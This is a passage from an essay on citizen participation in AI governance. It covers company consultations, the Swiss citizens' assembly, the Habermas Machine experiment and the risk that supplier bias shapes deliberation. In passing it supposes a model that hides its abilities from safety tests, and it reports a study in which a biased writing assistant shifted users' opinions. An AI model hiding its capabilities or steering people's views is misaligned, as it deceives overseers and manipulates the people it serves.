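In 2023, AI companies began asking the public how their models should behave. The table shows where the best-known attempts and the Swiss panel fall on Arnstein's ladder.

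| Process | Participants | Question | What the organiser did next | Rung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 US adults, selected to match the population | Which principles should a chatbot follow? | Trained a research model on the answers and later gave Claude one of the principles | Placation |
| OpenAI's grants for democratic inputs, 2023 | Ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applications | How could the public help set rules for AI? | Set up a team to collect public input | Consultation |
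| Meta's Community Forum, 2023 | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US | What principles should guide chatbots? | Said the results would inform its work | Consultation |
| Meta's Community Forum, 2024 | Nearly 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey | How should AI agents treat their users? | Said the results would inform its work | Consultation |
| Swiss citizens' assembly, 2025 | 40 residents, chosen by stratified lottery | What should Switzerland do about AI? | Published 20 proposals | Consultation |

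#### What the companies asked

Anthropic ran its process with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. Participants used a website called Polis, where people write short statements and vote on each other's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed irrelevant and duplicate statements, kept those with broad support across groups that otherwise disagreed, and turned them into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. About half of it overlapped with the constitution Anthropic's staff had written. A model trained on the public's version showed less social bias than one trained on the staff's, and did about as well on language and maths.

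This design gave articulate participants little advantage, because statements were only a sentence or two long and everyone had the same number of votes. But participants never talked to each other, and the organisers selected people with some familiarity with AI, which left out many of those with the least access to it. Anthropic also decided what to do with the results. In 2024 it added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its commercial model.

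OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test methods such as video discussions and AI-moderated debates. The grants funded methods, so participants' opinions in the trials decided nothing. In 2025, OpenAI had about 1,000 people in 19 countries judge how its models should answer difficult requests, compared their views with its written guidelines, and changed some of the guidelines where the two differed. This gave participants more influence than most surveys do, but OpenAI chose the requests and decided which disagreements to act on.

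Meta ran its forums with Stanford University as Deliberative Polls. In 2023, a majority in each country thought it was acceptable for chatbots to use people's past conversations to improve their answers, and to seem human, as long as users knew. These views suited Meta, which wanted to build such products. They could still be sincere, but the company asked about the design of chatbots and not, for example, about whether an outside body should approve chatbots before release. Stanford ran a joint forum on AI agents for Meta and several other companies in late 2025.

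In *Position*, which proposes a public "right to AI", Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) adapt Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation to AI. They write that when a company leads the process, people's influence depends on how far the company chooses to use their input. They also warn of "participation-washing", in which organisers invite people but give them no real power to decide. That label seems too harsh for Anthropic and OpenAI, which did change something in response to public input. But participants in all of these processes could only advise and had no way to object if a company ignored them.

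#### What the Swiss panel decided

The Swiss panel had a much wider remit. On the first weekend, its members heard from experts and two members of parliament, and grouped their concerns into eight clusters. On the second weekend, they cut these to five issues, wrote proposals in small groups, and settled the final wording together on a large screen, voting where they disagreed. They asked for a federal AI office, an independent body to audit AI for ethical compliance, a label for human-made work, and a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses.

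Private access to AI made little difference to the panel's deliberations because members deliberated without it. The organisers had more influence. A professor from the EPFL AI Center gave the introduction and took part in the expert hearings. One of the 20 proposals calls for lasting funding for AI research and names EPFL first among its examples. Members viewed AI more favourably at the end than at the start.

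These facts don't prove bias. In the survey beforehand, 57% of respondents trusted universities to develop AI responsibly and 10% trusted technology companies, so the public may simply favour university research. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. But people can't easily judge whether an introduction to an unfamiliar subject left something out. A panel on a rule for AI developers would need an organiser with nothing to gain from AI funding and witnesses chosen by several parties who disagree.

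No government had asked the Swiss panel for advice or promised to respond to its proposals. The organisers describe the proposals as a basis for later debate.

#### Plans for government assemblies

Governments may soon commission assemblies of their own. An Irish parliamentary committee has recommended a citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics, one of 85 recommendations in its first interim report (Irish Legal News, *Call for citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics*). A stakeholder assembly that met in Edinburgh in March 2026 called for a permanent citizens' assembly on AI and society (University of Edinburgh, *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*). Fortune (2023) published a more ambitious proposal for a global assembly to set the limits of AI and write a bill of rights, with local assemblies to work out specific policies. The global part looks far harder, since no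 government could carry out its decisions.

### AI as an aid to discussion

AI could also help the members of a panel. McKinney lists eleven ways to use it over the course of a citizens' assembly, and Reber's *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2025) discusses moderation, translation, summaries and help with writing. Such help could matter most to members who read slowly or speak the local language badly.

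In a mini-public, unlike in ordinary life, the organiser can also give everyone the same model and the same training. Equal access of this kind closed most of the gap between more and less educated people in the Argentine experiment, though AI would probably help less in live discussion than it did with writing.

The best-known experiment on AI mediation is by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who published it in 2024. They called their system the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It worked in steps:

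1. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age.
2. A language model drafted several statements that might express the group's common view.
3. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule picked the winner.
4. Members criticised the winning statement, and the system revised it.

More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about 8 percentage points. The revised statements gave weight to minority criticism as well as to the majority's view. The researchers got similar results with a sample of about 200 people chosen to resemble the British population.

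The experiment by Tessler and colleagues is good evidence that a model can write a statement that people with different views can accept, and today's models are far better than the one they used. It is weaker evidence that AI can replace a moderator, because the human mediators were other participants, not trained professionals, and group members exchanged text with the system without talking to each other. Reber complains that much of this field is an "engineers' democracy" that offers better surveys instead of deliberation, which describes the experiment fairly well.

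Agreement is also a questionable goal, because a group can agree simply by choosing vague words. The developer, the accountants and the tenants might all support "Developers should report serious incidents promptly" while still disagreeing about what "serious" means. Lupia and Norton (2017) point out that researchers commonly treat consensus or compromise as a sign that deliberation has worked.

#### Who supplies the tool

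Whoever supplies the AI could influence the result, even without meaning to. In a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side, and it changed both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. Reber's project focuses on political bias in language models, and he thinks few AI platforms for civic participation are guided by a clear idea of the democratic principles they should follow.

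If one model summarises every group's discussion, its bias affects all the summaries in the same way, whereas if each group has its own human moderator, the moderators' biases differ and partly cancel out, like the guesses in Page's formula. The risk is greatest when the model's supplier has a stake in the question. In the invented case, the developer might offer the office its best model for free, and a panel on the duties of AI developers would then read summaries of its own discussion written by the developer's model.

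The office could reduce this risk cheaply by having models from two rival companies summarise each discussion, publishing the instructions it gave them, and letting members correct the summary of what they said. Both companies might still benefit from lighter rules, so members should be able to refuse AI altogether, as the Swiss panel did.

### The case for leaving it to experts

Many questions about AI are technical, and a representative group won't necessarily answer them well. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet showed how the accuracy of a group's majority vote depends on the accuracy of its members. If 41 people each have an independent 55% chance of being right, the majority is right about 74% of the time. If each has only a 45% chance, the majority is right about 26% of the time, which is worse than asking one of them at random. On some AI questions, most people might well start with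 the same wrong idea, such as believing that a model must be safe if it passes a safety test.

In *Can Mini-Publics Make Wise Decisions?*, Schuttevaar rejects the objection that citizens' biases and ignorance make their judgements unwise. One reason to agree is that panels hear from experts before they decide. Experts also have blind spots, as the planners in Denver did. However, hearing from experts helps only if they have the relevant facts, and a panel can't check a claim about an unreleased model any better than the state office can.

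Dividing the questions between citizens and experts makes more sense than choosing one group to answer them all. Xiyue (2026), a supporter of citizens' assemblies, argues in the blog post *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* that people need to examine where assemblies are particularly well suited to AI. In the invented case, specialists should judge whether a test can detect a model that hides its abilities. A citizens' panel is better placed to decide whether wrongful rejections should count as serious incidents and whether the public should see the reports. Some questions need both groups. For example, whether developers get three days or fifteen to report an incident depends on how long an investigation takes and how much risk the public will accept while it waits.

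Surveys could answer some of the questions about values at lower cost, but people can only choose among the options they know. Arnstein describes surveys in which poor mothers asked for small playgrounds. She thought the mothers might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free health insurance was possible. Similarly, a tenant who has never heard of an incident register won't ask for one in a survey.

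#### Slow panels and ignored advice

Mini-publics are slow. The Swiss organisers collected survey answers over several weeks, held the two weekends in November, and published their report in February. That process would not fit into a 60-day comment period. The office could convene the panel before it writes the draft, which would also give members a say before officials commit themselves. A permanent assembly, as the Edinburgh group proposes, would avoid the setup time, though its members could become insiders unless new ones regularly replaced them. Slowness matters less for lasting questions, such as who may read incident reports, than for the details of tests that may be out of date within months.

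Advisory panels can also make decisions that officials have already made appear legitimate. At a meeting in New Haven in the 1960s, city officials presented a finished funding proposal to about 300 residents and asked for a show of hands on each part, such as who favoured a health clinic. An observer compared this to asking who favours motherhood. Deliberative Democracy Digest's *Gatekeepers or Guardians?* argues that researchers should examine how a panel and the body that commissioned it deal with each other, because a process can look inclusive while shifting little power.

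Public participation can go wrong even when the process is serious, as it did in France. In 2019 and 2020, 150 citizens chosen by lot spent months writing climate proposals, which President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass on "without filter". His government then dropped or weakened many of them. Members gave the government an average mark of 3.3 out of 10 for how well it had taken their proposals into account.

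Ireland's assembly on abortion had a clearer path to a decision. Its 99 citizens recommended changing the constitution, parliament put the question to a referendum in 2018, and 66% of voters agreed. Few AI rules are important or simple enough for a referendum. Requiring parliament to respond to an assembly's recommendations would suit them better. In the German-speaking part of Belgium, parliament has to debate what its citizens' assemblies recommend and give reasons for rejecting any recommendation.

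The state office could accept the same duty for a panel on its draft rule. The office would still make the decision, so the panel would remain below partnership on Arnstein's ladder, and the developer could still sue or lobby the governor afterwards. But if the office refused to count wrongful rejections as incidents, it would have to explain why publicly, and the tenants could take its answer to a reporter or a legislator.
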